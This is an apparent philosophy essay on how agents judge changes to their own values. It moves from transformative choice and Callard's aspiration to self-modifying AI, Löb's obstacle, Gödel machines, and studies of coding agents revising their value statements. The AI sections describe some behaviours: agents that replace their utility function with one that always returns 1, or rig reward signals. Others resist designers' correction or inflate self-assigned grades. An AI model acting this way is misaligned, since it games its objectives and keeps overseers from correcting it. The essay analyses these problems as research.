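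Paul and Sunstein pointed out that a nudge can create the approval that seems to justify it. If a government nudges someone who prefers a childless life into adopting, and she comes to love the child, she will approve of the nudge, but she will approve because it changed her values. In a later article, *"As Judged by Themselves"* (2025), they say that the test gives no single answer about such choices, since people might be happy with either option. They suggest that direct measures of welfare might provide an answer, despite serious doubts about whether the two lives are comparable.

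Asking people both before and after the nudge does not always solve this, as a case from Pettigrew shows. A man values adopting a child at 128 and remaining childless at 120. If he adopts, he will value life as a parent at only 12, but the childless life even less, at 8. He would approve of a nudge towards adoption both before and after, yet it would take him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12. If his present self gets three quarters of the weight and his future self one quarter, adopting is worth 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12, or 99, which is less than the 120 for remaining childless.

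Pettigrew therefore still asks at both times, but each time uses the weighted average in place of the person's values at that time. This blocks the nudge in that case but allows it in another. Suppose someone now values adopting at 8 and remaining childless at 12, but as a parent would value adopting at 128. With the same weights, adopting scores 38 against 12, so the government may nudge her into it against her present preference. Any later value for adopting above 24 would have been enough. If the weights are fixed in advance, a nudge that produces strong enough approval will always pass, so the test limits Paul and Sunstein's problem but doesn't remove it.

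It at least uses the weights of the person being nudged, but many people have never set any. Pettigrew says that in that case the government needs strong evidence of what weights they would set, because a government free to choose people's ends for them would have too much power.

### Can we compare utilities between selves?

These averages need a common scale, just as comparing the two scientists' totals did. If the parent's 9 corresponds to only 4.5 on the present self's scale, then with equal weights having a child scores 3.75 instead of 6 and no longer ties.

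Pettigrew argues that comparisons within one person are easier than comparisons between people, because a later self remembers a good deal about what earlier selves thought and felt. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that people often remember badly how much they valued an experience. If selves can differ as much as separate people do, comparing them may be just as hard. Pettigrew's proposal for a common scale, the matching intervals solution, adjusts the selves' utility functions to each other. One could, for instance, find a difference that matters equally to both selves, such as that between a good night's sleep and a bad one, and use it as the unit. One would still have to match the zero points. Because the parent and the childless woman are alternatives, adding 2 to all of the parent's utilities would raise the score for having a child without changing the score for remaining childless.

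### If the selves also disagree about evidence

Pettigrew averages utilities but not credences. He thinks that a person's selves all want true beliefs, so her present self can treat the others' opinions as evidence and rely on the result without wronging anyone. He adapts an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec. Ten people judge a series of claims from the same evidence, each by a different method. On each claim, nine of them agree and are right and one is wrong, but who is wrong varies unpredictably. If your method favours a claim, you should be 90% confident in it. If you then ask one of the others at random and they disagree, you should drop to 50%, and if they agree, you can be certain. The same calculation would apply if the other nine were your future selves.

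This works because the example includes a track record that everybody accepts. Without one, the present self has to use her present standard of evidence to estimate how reliable her later self's method is. A later self who rejects that standard could object to being judged by it.

A person's selves can also agree about every probability but differ over how to value accuracy. Pettigrew mentions this possibility but leaves open whether she should then use her present measure of accuracy or combine those of all her selves. Suppose her present self takes off four points for a false belief and her later self takes off one. As with the penalties for language models' wrong answers, her present self must be more than 80% confident before believing something, and her later self more than 50%. Both think a certain claim is 70% likely. As in the child's case, whether she should believe it depends on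 how the selves are weighted. Equal weights give an average penalty of 2.5 and a threshold of about 71%, so she should suspend judgement. A weight of 0.4 on the present self gives a penalty of 2.2 and a threshold of about 69%, so she should believe the claim.

A disagreement about evidence could also affect how she chooses the weights, since she needs some standard for judging arguments about them. Pettigrew says that an impossibility theorem by the economist Philippe Mongin does not apply to his theory because he averages only utilities and uses present credences throughout. He could no longer give that defence if fairness to a later self meant averaging credences as well.

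## Can you work toward a value you do not yet hold?

Paul and Pettigrew both start with someone who faces a decision and must settle which values to judge it by. Agnes Callard thinks people seldom acquire a new value by making such a decision. In her view, they learn to value things, often over years, and she argues that this can be rational even though they don't fully understand at the start what they are working toward. *Proleptic Reasons* (Callard 2016) describes the kind of reason that guides such learning, and her book *Aspiration* (2018) develops the idea.

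*Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes two common assumptions that Callard rejects. One is that a rational action must serve a desire the person already has. The other is that changes in people's values merely happen to them. People can cause such changes, for instance by taking a drug that reduces their craving for cigarettes, but Callard thinks that learning to value something is a different kind of activity.

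On Callard's account, even becoming a parent is a gradual change. As Thomason (2019) explains in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, prospective parents have usually imagined being parents and spent time with children to see what it would be like. The change is already under way when they finally say "let's go for it". Callard says that the full justification for such a change comes only at the end, but that people who know more about the value can often tell before then how a learner is doing.

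### The music student

Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. She wants a good grade, but unlike some of her classmates, she wouldn't be happy to get one without learning to appreciate music. She doesn't appreciate it much yet, so she promises herself chocolate for listening to the end of a symphony, a reward a music lover wouldn't need.

In *Conversations with Tyler's Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything* (2018), Callard says that such a student's reason for taking the class has two sides. The distal side concerns the person she hopes to become. If asked why she is taking it, she may say that classical music has great value in itself, but this will sound hollow because she can't say much more. The proximate side consists of motives she already understands and may find embarrassing, such as wanting the grade or wanting to be like people she admires. Callard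 calls the whole a proleptic reason, which is a reason that a person knows is an incomplete version of one she hopes to grasp later.

Callard explains why she counts this as one reason and not two in a passage quoted in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019). If the student mentioned only the value of music, she would be pretending to love it more than she does, while mentioning only the grade would make her sound like the classmates who care about nothing else. Listing both as separate motives would describe a music lover who, oddly, was taking a music appreciation class.

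Internalists hold that a person's reasons must follow from the desires she already has. Callard thinks proleptic reasons don't fit this view, because the student is trying to acquire a desire, not to satisfy one. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she says that a list of the student's present desires leaves out the change the student is making, just as a list of a flying arrow's positions at different instants would leave out its motion.

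### Ambition and conflict

Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition, which is the pursuit of something whose value one already fully understands. Someone who wants a million dollars and knows exactly what she would get out of it is ambitious. She can succeed without changing her values. Ambition can turn into aspiration, as when someone takes a job for rewards she understands and then finds she has much to learn about what makes the work worth doing.

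In the chapter *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) discusses a banker who left Wall Street for clown school, an example the philosopher Jean Hampton had used to show how people can shape their own lives. Callard is struck by how little the banker had to learn. He had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager, so he needed the courage to resist other people's expectations, but he didn't need a new value.

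People who work toward a new value often have to give up an outlook they like. A woman who calls herself child-free by choice may see her life as one of freedom for work, friendship and travel. If she starts trying to see what is good about raising children, she will have two points of view, and Callard thinks they are too far apart for her to add up the reasons on both sides. If so, she could not use Pettigrew's weighted average. Callard thinks she resolves the conflict by aspiring, which means working her way into one point of view and out of the other. She might practise, look for people to learn from, and avoid whatever tempts her back.

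This describes how someone can move between two outlooks, but not how she should decide which way to go. Callard gives examples of movement in both directions. Fiercely independent people become devoted parents, and couples who could not imagine a future without children come to embrace life without them. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, notes that Callard admits she has not explained how people come to take a side in such a conflict. He considers this a serious gap, because she set out to show that aspiration resolves the conflict.

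### The paradox of self-creation

Callard adapts a paradox from Galen Strawson, who used it to argue against moral responsibility. Suppose a man who values his health comes to value exercise. If the new value follows from the old one, he has only worked out what he was already committed to. If it doesn't follow, he must have acquired it by accident, on a whim or through someone else's influence. So either the value isn't really new or the change isn't his own doing.

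The paradox remains even if he used to hate exercise and had to overcome this, because he could have stopped caring about his health instead. If he kept that value because it mattered more to him, he was still following his old values, and if nothing made it matter more, his choice was arbitrary. The same paradox applies to how an earlier version of him came to value his health, and eventually to a child too young to have shaped himself.

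Callard finds two requirements in the paradox. One self must supply the standards for the other, or the change would be random. The later self must also have a value that doesn't derive from the earlier self's values, or nothing would be new. These requirements conflict only if the earlier self supplies the standards, as many philosophers assume. Joseph Raz, for example, compares a person's commitments to promises that bind her later. Callard argues that the later self supplies the standards for the earlier one. The music student hopes for the approval of the music lover she will become, instead of approving of that person in advance.

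This makes sense of behaviour that would otherwise look like the opposite of appreciation, such as a student pinching herself to stay awake at a concert. She is not enjoying the music. Callard says we can understand the pinching as a response to the value of music only because it is a step towards listening without having to pinch herself.

The student goes to the concert because of her present desires and beliefs. The appreciation she is working toward is the standard for judging whether those desires and beliefs were on the right track, so this does not require the future to cause the present.

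Callard also uses the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of a boat that its sailors must rebuild at sea. People often take this to mean that we can only repair the selves we already have. She replies that the sailors need not replace each plank with one of the same shape, so they could gradually turn a rowboat into a warship.

Callard's solution explains how a change of values can be someone's own work, but people can also change themselves for the worse. The scientist who changed her weighting in forty small steps did it herself, as did the colleague who went the other way. If each is judged by the values of their later self, both will pass. Callard needs another way to tell which later selves deserve the authority to judge the change.

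### Do ordinary reasons do the same work?

Katsafanas doubts that anyone needs proleptic reasons to explain such changes. He used to hate running but wanted to enjoy it, because it took him outdoors and cleared his mind. It became easier with practice, and he began to notice things he liked about it, such as a sense of control over his tiredness. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. His reasons for running changed as he did, but he had ordinary reasons at every stage.

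Katsafanas also denies that a reason must be of a special kind if it isn't just the sum of separate desires. A good athlete wants to win, but against opponents who might beat him. This is more than a desire to win plus a desire for difficulty, since he could make things difficult by putting rocks in his socks. Yet nobody finds his reason mysterious. It is also not unusual to understand one's goal only partly. The music student can say that music seems valuable to her, or that people she respects love it and she wants to understand why. Katsafanas considers either a perfectly good reason to take the class.

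Wolfson also thinks a partial grasp of a value is enough to start working toward it. Someone who has heard a piece of music and liked it already has some acquaintance with its value, and wants more. He complains that Callard's student respects music without seeming to want to listen to it, which makes it hard to see why she began.

Callard answers that explaining each action separately misses what the actions are for. A love of the outdoors would have given Katsafanas a reason to go for a walk, but it doesn't by itself explain why he tried to enjoy running. Curiosity might explain why the student goes to one concert, but it explains less well why she keeps going after several have bored her. Katsafanas can reply that several ordinary motives together, including the wish to enjoy running, explain his persistence.

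He seems right that such motives can make the effort rational, and it helps that people can examine them beforehand. The student can ask whether she enjoyed anything she heard, and whether her teacher's other recommendations have been good. Callard also describes well how the student regards these motives. The student treats them as inadequate and expects to replace them, so it would be a mistake to judge the class only by whether it satisfied them.

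### Aspiration or indoctrination?

Someone joining a sect could describe himself the way the music student does. He senses something valuable in its teachings that he can't yet put into words. He feels his doubts reflect his own limitations, relies on people who are further along, and hopes to become a believer who will look back with approval.

Callard would say that the recruit isn't aspiring if the sect's values are false. She regards aspiration as a form of learning, and as she told Marshall, "you cannot learn what is not the case." She came to this view while trying to describe someone who aspires to be a gangster. She says in Conversations with Tyler that every version of the story worked equally well as a story about ambition, but she didn't have this problem with the student. Her definition separates the two cases, but the recruit can't use it to tell which is his, because he thinks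 the sect's values are true. Callard accepts that aspirants can't be sure they even want the value while they are still learning.

Thomason points out that people may not know whether they are learning to like something or only pretending to. Someone who takes up yoga may not be able to tell whether she feels relaxed or is just telling herself so, and her friends may wonder too, especially if she is under social pressure to enjoy it. She may find out in time, but that doesn't help her while she is deciding whether to continue.

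Callard thinks other people can help at this stage. In a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *become your future self*, she says that at some point it becomes appropriate for someone to tell the learner "try harder, you can do this" or "give up, this isn't working for you". Only someone who has expertise in the subject and knows the learner is entitled to say this, because the judgement rests on the learner's work so far and on whether she seems able to reach the end.

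A music teacher may be well placed to make that judgement. But the people who know a sect's teachings best are usually its leaders, and they can tell the recruit how close he is to believing without knowing whether he should believe. He could find out whether they ever advise a sincere and hard-working follower to give up. If they tell everyone to try harder, their encouragement carries no information about him. He could also talk to people who understood the teachings well and left.

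Another sign is whether the learner needs less help over time. Callard compares the aspirant to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who gradually replaces a helper's support with her own balance. If the recruit's leaders discourage him from ever judging for himself, he has reason to be suspicious. His independence would be weaker evidence that the teachings are sound, since someone who has absorbed false teachings can also apply them without help.

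### Learning why a picture is not a proof

A mathematics student might work toward a standard of reasoning in a similar way. Suppose she sees a drawing of one dot with an L-shaped border of 3 dots added to make a square of 4, and then another border of 5 added to make a square of 9. She is convinced that the first n odd numbers always add up to n², and can't see why her teacher wants a proof. She wants a good grade, but she has also noticed that her teacher sees something in proofs that she doesn't.

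The teacher then cuts an 8-by-8 square into two triangles and two four-sided pieces, and rearranges them into what looks like a 5-by-13 rectangle. The area seems to have grown from 64 to 65. The student can do both multiplications herself, so she knows without trusting anyone that the picture has misled her, though she may need help finding the mistake. The sloping sides of the triangles rise 3 units in 8, while those of the other pieces rise 2 in 5. The rectangle's apparent diagonal is therefore slightly bent, which leaves a long, thin gap with an area of 1.

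She now has an ordinary reason to learn to write proofs, since she already wanted to avoid false conclusions. For the odd numbers, she can start from this equation:

(n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1

The right-hand side is the odd number that comes after the first n. So if the first n odd numbers add up to n², the first n + 1 add up to (n + 1)². The rule holds for n = 1, so it holds for every whole number after that. She can check the algebra alone, but at first she needs her teacher to tell her whether an argument leaves anything out.

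She can measure her progress by looking for gaps in a classmate's proof before seeing the teacher's corrections. If she finds more of them each month, she is learning her teacher's standard and needs less help to apply it. She can test the standard itself by looking for cases where a step the teacher rejected led to a false result, or by showing some proofs to a mathematician who has never met her teacher.

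Later she may value proofs for more than safety. She might notice that 2n + 1 is also the number of dots in each new border, so the proof explains why the picture works, and she might start to want such explanations even for results that nobody doubts. At the start, she couldn't have judged how much she would value these explanations. Her teacher could have judged from her work whether she was likely to come to value them, and told her to try harder or give up. But a physicist who has done well with pictures might still think she spends too much time on proofs. She and the physicist weigh certainty and explanation against time differently, and her progress in writing proofs doesn't show which of them is right.

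## Can an AI system judge a revision of its own standards?

Callard's learners change slowly, with teachers who can check their progress. An AI program that can edit its own code or instructions could replace its standards in a single step, perhaps with nobody else to judge the change. In most of the theory about such programs, the program judges the change by the standard it already has. Most experiments instead use a test score that the program cannot alter.

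### Rating the future by present or later goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that submits its moves as text and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each one. Its utility function is the latest reward. Because of a bug, the program can also submit a command that replaces this function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it calculates the value of its future.

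Suppose the program expects an average reward of 0.6 per move if it keeps its utility function but only 0.1 if it switches, because a program that rates every outcome as satisfactory has no reason to look for good moves. Suppose also that each reward counts nine tenths as much as the one before. A steady reward of r per move is then worth r × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 10r.

| Type of agent | How it calculates | Keep | Switch |
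|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for how its later moves will change | 6 | 1 |
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have later | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming its later moves will stay the same | 6 | 6 |

The realistic agent keeps its utility function and the hedonistic one switches. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might switch by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. A realistic agent may still rewrite its code, for instance to run faster, but every version it adopts will choose equally well as judged by the original utility function.

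The hedonistic agent follows the rule of later values, and so picks the standard that is easiest to satisfy.

The realistic agent avoids this but protects its present standard whether or not it is a good one. Everitt and colleagues measure success by the original utility function, and point out that if the designers got that function wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. Some designers want an agent's utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, but a realistic agent would have a reason to turn itself into one that no longer learns. The theorem also does not rule out the agent reprogramming the chessboard to send high rewards, which would leave its utility function intact but make the rewards meaningless.

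### Proving that a successor's reasoning is sound

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each change to itself would do. In practice, an agent could not check in advance every decision that a more capable successor would make. It might instead try to prove that the successor's reasoning is sound, meaning that whatever the successor proves is true. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to such a proof, based on a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

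The theorem applies to formal systems that can do arithmetic and reason about their own proofs. Suppose such a system can prove, for some statement φ, that if φ is provable then φ is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove φ itself. With □ for "the system can prove", the theorem is:

□(□φ → φ) → □φ

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out a derivation. In words, it goes roughly as follows:

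1. Suppose the system proves that if φ is provable, then φ is true.
2. Construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ is true".
3. If the system can prove ψ, it can also prove that ψ is provable. Putting these together, it can prove φ.
4. The system can carry out step 3 for itself, so it proves that if ψ is provable, φ is provable too. With step 1, it follows that if ψ is provable, φ is true.
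5. But that is just what ψ says, so the system has now proved ψ. By step 3, it can prove φ.

Now let φ be "0 = 1". A system that could prove its own soundness could prove that if "0 = 1" is provable, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem it could then prove that 0 = 1. So a system that proves its own soundness is inconsistent.

An agent therefore cannot prove that a successor with the same axioms is sound, even if the successor is an exact copy. It may be able to prove the soundness of a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls this inability to establish trust the Löbian obstacle. A tiling agent creates similar or better versions of itself, which then do the same.

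The obstacle rules out only one very demanding kind of approval, which requires proof that a method never errs. It is compatible with Lewis's requirement of immodesty, because an agent can expect its method to be at least as accurate as rival methods without such a proof. The obstacle also gives the agent no reason to think its successor is unsound.

### Trust without proof

One reply, suggested in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), is to let the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying program, this could mean making parts of its code off limits. The paper also reports two earlier constructions in which each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next, without the agents' reasoning power falling below a set level.

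A more recent reply relies on probability. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this to find conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to modify itself.

Some decision rules fail this test even when the agent's goals stay the same. In one of their examples, a being that can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks you for $10. If it lands tails, you get $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Once you know the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you money, and under the two most popular decision theories you should refuse. But before the toss, being someone who would pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10, or $45. An agent that uses either theory therefore has a reason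 to rewrite itself before the toss. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that an agent's self-modifications do not affect what it observes.

Demski and colleagues use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. An updateless agent would pay the $10 anyway, so it has no need to rewrite itself. Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses a complete plan for every situation at the start. If only behaviour affects the outcome, any plan that involves self-modification can be replaced by an equally good plan that produces the same behaviour without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because no realistic agent can settle all its future choices in one calculation.

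They also prove a theorem about an agent that makes each choice as it arises and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. This is closer to trusting a successor, but the theorem requires strong assumptions. A modification can change the agent's response to only one situation, and the agent must estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about estimates. If the agent's estimate falls short by at most ε, the advantage it sees in modifying itself is also at most ε. Under further conditions, the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

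Demski and colleagues point out, however, that an agent cannot learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because some of the consequences are always still to come.

These theorems give the conditions under which an agent can keep its present way of deciding. They provide a way to judge a successor with different values only by how well it would serve the agent's present values.

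### From proofs to test scores

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program called the Gödel machine. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. In a passage quoted in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Schmidhuber says that the machine must first prove a rewrite of the utility function "useful according to the present utility function". The machine therefore judges a new standard by the old one. A Gödel machine that gave accuracy a weight of 0.7 could change it to 0.3 only if it proved that the change would increase expected utility as calculated with the 0.7 weight.

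Such proofs are hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace them with statistical evidence that a change improves a specified score, which stays fixed throughout. They also limit the total risk of accepting bad changes over a whole series. A 5% limit, for example, could allow a 0.5% risk for each of ten changes. Stricter limits let through fewer bad changes, but they also miss more improvements or require more testing.

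The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) rewrites its own prompts and code, guided by its performance on a task. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) contrasts such systems, which seek benchmark gains, with Schmidhuber's, which need proofs. In them, the benchmark replaces the utility function as the fixed standard.

Hyperagents (2026) can change more of itself. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) explains that it combines an agent that performs tasks and an agent that edits it in one program. The program can therefore rewrite the procedure that produces its next modification. A fixed test can still judge such a change, because a better editing procedure should improve results on the tasks. If the program could rewrite the test as well, it would be in the same position as the chess program with the bug.

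#### Why a fixed test can still fail

Even an agent whose standard never changes cannot always tell whether a modification is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers a gate, a procedure that must accept or reject every proposed change in a finite time. Suppose a program succeeds if it outputs 1, and the current program outputs 0. Someone proposes a replacement that contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the replacement itself. The replacement then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate either accepts a change that is no improvement or rejects a real improvement.

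No gate can therefore be right about every possible change. Moser and colleagues show that making random choices doesn't help a gate that must be right at least two thirds of the time in every case. A search procedure that only has to find one improvement among the proposals also fails, even if it can read the code of the program that generates them.

A gate can avoid bad changes by rejecting whatever it can't prove to be good, as the Gödel machine does, but it will then miss some real improvements. It can also test every proposal on a finite list for a limited time, which will find an improvement if the list contains one, as measured by that test. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids both this problem and Löb's by judging behaviour only within a fixed period of simulation.

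Moser and colleagues describe another way limited tests can fail, constructing a series of changes that each raise the limited score and lower the true one. Suppose a test runs each version of a program for a minute, and each new version gains one point in that minute but loses two afterwards. After ten changes, the program is ten points better on the test and ten points worse overall. The scientist who changed her weights in forty small steps had a similar problem, because she checked each step only against the weights she held at the time.

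### Coding agents that rewrote their values

Liang and colleagues studied agents running on Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic. Each agent had a program to improve and a file of instructions, which included a short statement of values to guide choices that the task left open. They based the statements on the four broad types in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of human values:

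- Openness to change: prefer a bold transformation to a small, safe adjustment.
- Conservation: take the smallest well-tested step, and stop once a problem is solved.
- Self-enhancement: beat the standing record, and keep control of the tools that did it.
- Self-transcendence: write code that other people can follow, and take no more than a fair share of computing power.

One control group had instructions stating that the agent had no inherent values, and the other had a placebo of similar length about late-afternoon light, birdsong and winter coastlines.

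The agents worked on six coding tasks. In one, from a programming contest, the program must draw a polygon around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. The others were packing circles into a square, matching product records, playing the game 2048, finding formulas that fit data, and playing a difficult version of Tetris. Each set of values had ten runs per task, and each run had 15 iterations of up to half an hour. Agents could carry saved code and notes between iterations but had no other memory. Before each iteration, the experimenters' software restored the original values. Afterwards, a separate program scored the results on data kept outside the agents' workspace.

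Openness did best across the six tasks. An openness run had roughly a 69% chance of beating a run without values and a 31% chance of losing to it, a difference of 0.38. Conservation and self-transcendence did worse than no values, with differences of −0.27 and −0.16. Self-enhancement and the placebo made no significant difference. Results varied by task. On the 2048 task, self-enhancement had the highest average and openness made little difference.

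The values also affected what the agents built. In the contest task, every openness agent's final program searched freely over possible shapes, while every conservation agent kept to a method that built the polygon from columns. Openness agents usually wrote longer, more complex programs. On the two tasks where Liang and colleagues had language models rate how easy the code was to maintain, the openness agents' code scored lower on average than the conservation agents' code. Someone who cared more about maintenance than about points could reasonably prefer conservation.

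#### When the agents could revise the values

Liang and colleagues repeated the contest task with agents that could edit their values in every iteration and keep the edits. The average scores were as follows:

| Starting values | Values fixed | Agents could revise values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 542,313 |
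| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from roughly 60,000 points to 20,000. Only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were statistically significant. The average of all six groups hardly changed, from about 548,000 to 546,000.

Revision therefore helped the agents with the worst values and harmed those with the best, although all of them could check their work against a fixed practice score. The time spent editing probably doesn't explain the harm, since the group that started without values did no worse when it could write some. According to a preliminary reading, the statements grew to several times their original length, and most became specific to the task. Perhaps the agents turned them into notes on how to solve the problem, which would have made the groups more alike.

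Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee the design of values. The result for openness supports this conclusion, but the agents improved on the conservation statement, which Liang and colleagues had also written, with help from a language model. Another experiment counts against leaving the design to AI. A research agent wrote two sets of values based on papers about AI, and neither did better than having no values.

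The study can't show whether an agent can judge a change in its ultimate aim, because the outside scorer never changed. The rules against weakening the tests also stayed fixed, under a heading that described them as "not yours to revalue". An agent that found that boldness earned more points could become bolder without asking whether points were the right aim. Laudan described this kind of revision, in which people change a method to serve an aim they keep. The scientist choosing between weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has no outside scorer to consult.

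Researchers also can't tell from the scores which standard an agent used to approve an edit. An agent with cautious values might have judged a bolder statement by its own values, by the bolder ones, or by the points it expected to earn. To tell these apart, researchers could show the same proposed statement to agents with different values and ask each to approve or reject it before it took effect. They could then repeat the test with a different scoring rule.

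Even a well-informed AI system might misjudge what a new statement would do. Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness statement as rules, as outcomes to weigh and as traits of character, trying to keep its content the same. All three versions scored lower on average than the original, two of them significantly. The new versions were also longer, so the framing may not have caused the drop, but a revision meant to preserve the values still changed the results.

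### Should an agent obey its own verdict?

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) challenges the assumption that an agent should drop a belief it judges unjustified. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify the belief. It may seem just as obvious that an agent should drop a standard it judges unjustified.

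In Agolli's example, an agent studies some software and correctly concludes that it has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that such investigations are usually faulty, but finds no mistake in this one. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent still believes the flaw exists. A designer could prevent such conflicts with a veto, a rule that withdraws any conclusion the self-assessment rejects.

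Some philosophers think a credible warning removes the justification for the belief. Others think the agent should give up the self-assessment, because the original reasoning was sound. Still others think both attitudes can be justified. Agolli says the veto has a better defence that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. If warnings are usually right and the agent can't tell which ones are wrong, it will do best by always obeying them.

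Suppose 1,000 conclusions receive warnings, and 900 of them rest on unsound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, and keeping an unsound one loses a point. The veto drops all 1,000 and scores 0, which is much better than the −800 from keeping them all.

But the agent may have information that its self-assessment cannot use. Suppose an internal signal is present for 95 of the 100 sound conclusions and only 45 of the 900 unsound ones. If the agent keeps only the 140 conclusions with the signal, it scores 50 (95 − 45). Suppose also that the self-assessment uses its own check and rejects 101 of the 140, of which 57 are sound and 44 are unsound. Vetoing those 101 would leave 38 sound conclusions and 1 unsound one, lowering the score to 37.

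The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions but wrong about 57 of the 101 for which the veto changes the outcome, so its good overall record doesn't justify giving it that power. Agolli proposes that a negative verdict should prompt further checks, and should force the agent to withdraw a conclusion only if there is evidence that doing so improves results in cases of disagreement. In the example, the agent should keep the 101 disputed conclusions but verify them before reporting.

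In other cases the self-assessment is right. Agolli describes an auditing agent that concludes a company paid an invoice twice because two entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. When the agent assesses its own reasoning, it rejects this inference. The conflict between conclusion and self-assessment isn't enough to distinguish this agent from the one that found the security flaw. Training an agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree is therefore risky, because it can succeed by making either of them worse.

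Agolli cites experiments in which models failed in both directions. Huang and colleagues found that models asked to review their answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Africa and Ting found that when a model's own grades determined its reward, the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy, which is close to what happens with the hedonistic chess program.

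It is less clear whether any current system has the useful internal signal that Agolli imagines. In a study by Orgad and colleagues, a classifier that read one model's internal states scored 0.85 at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model scored 0.74. So the model contained information about its errors that its reports did not fully reflect. But the study measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. Agolli accepts that the evidence does not yet establish that any system works as the argument requires.

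The case against the veto also depends on how much errors count, as Agolli acknowledges. If keeping an unsound conclusion lost two points instead of one, following the signal would score 5 (95 − 90), and adding the veto would raise the score to 36 (38 − 2). A cautious designer and a bold one could therefore disagree about whether to install the veto. The agent's record could not resolve their disagreement, just as track records could not resolve the choice between Jane and Elizabeth.

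## Can human overseers judge an AI's new standards?

The cautious and bold designers could at least agree on what the veto would do, but an overseer, the person or institution responsible for approving or rejecting changes to an AI system, may not understand a proposed change that well. The scientist choosing between two weightings judged a standard she would hold herself, and she could apply both to the same theories. An overseer judges a standard for another reasoner, perhaps one that can follow arguments the overseer can't. She also learns about the standard largely by working with the system, and doing so may change her own standards before she decides.

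### Extending human concepts to new cases

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI systems will have to do some philosophy even if people only want them to follow instructions safely. He means that they will have to extend concepts to unfamiliar cases. People learn a concept such as honesty from a limited range of situations. When they meet a new one, they compare their intuitions with general principles and adjust both until they fit. An AI system that learned about honesty in training has the same task when it meets a situation unlike any it was trained on.

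His main example is manipulation. Brainwashing clearly counts, but it is less clear when emotional rhetoric does. A system that could predict people's reactions far better than any parent or advertiser would constantly face choices without a familiar precedent. It couldn't always ask for guidance, because the situation might be too complicated to explain or there might be no time. It might also foresee that people would say yes to one phrasing of the question and no to another, so it would have to decide what counts as manipulation before it could ask.

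Carlsmith's test for such extensions is whether humans would endorse the reasoning on reflection. He calls reasoning that passes human-like philosophy, and avoids calling it correct because some questions may have no correct answer. People who share moral practices might extend them differently to the use of pigs in medical experiments, and could still care that an AI system extends them the way they would. He expects advanced systems to be capable of human-like philosophy, since they will know how humans reason, and thinks the harder problem is to make them disposed to do it. A system's concepts need not match human ones exactly. A system with a slightly different concept of honesty may still behave honestly wherever it matters, and nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that a system shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives.

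The test is more flexible than judging by the old standard, because reflection can overturn what people now believe. Someone who thinks eating meat is fine may decide on reflection that it is wrong. An overseer therefore can't reject a new standard just because it conflicts with her present opinion. But she has to estimate what she would think after reflection, and other people might reach a different answer. Jane and Elizabeth, for example, could each reflect carefully and still endorse their own attitude to error. Carlsmith accepts that people might disagree even after reflection, and says the test then depends on which humans the system is supposed to serve.

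### Could an AI find better answers than ours?

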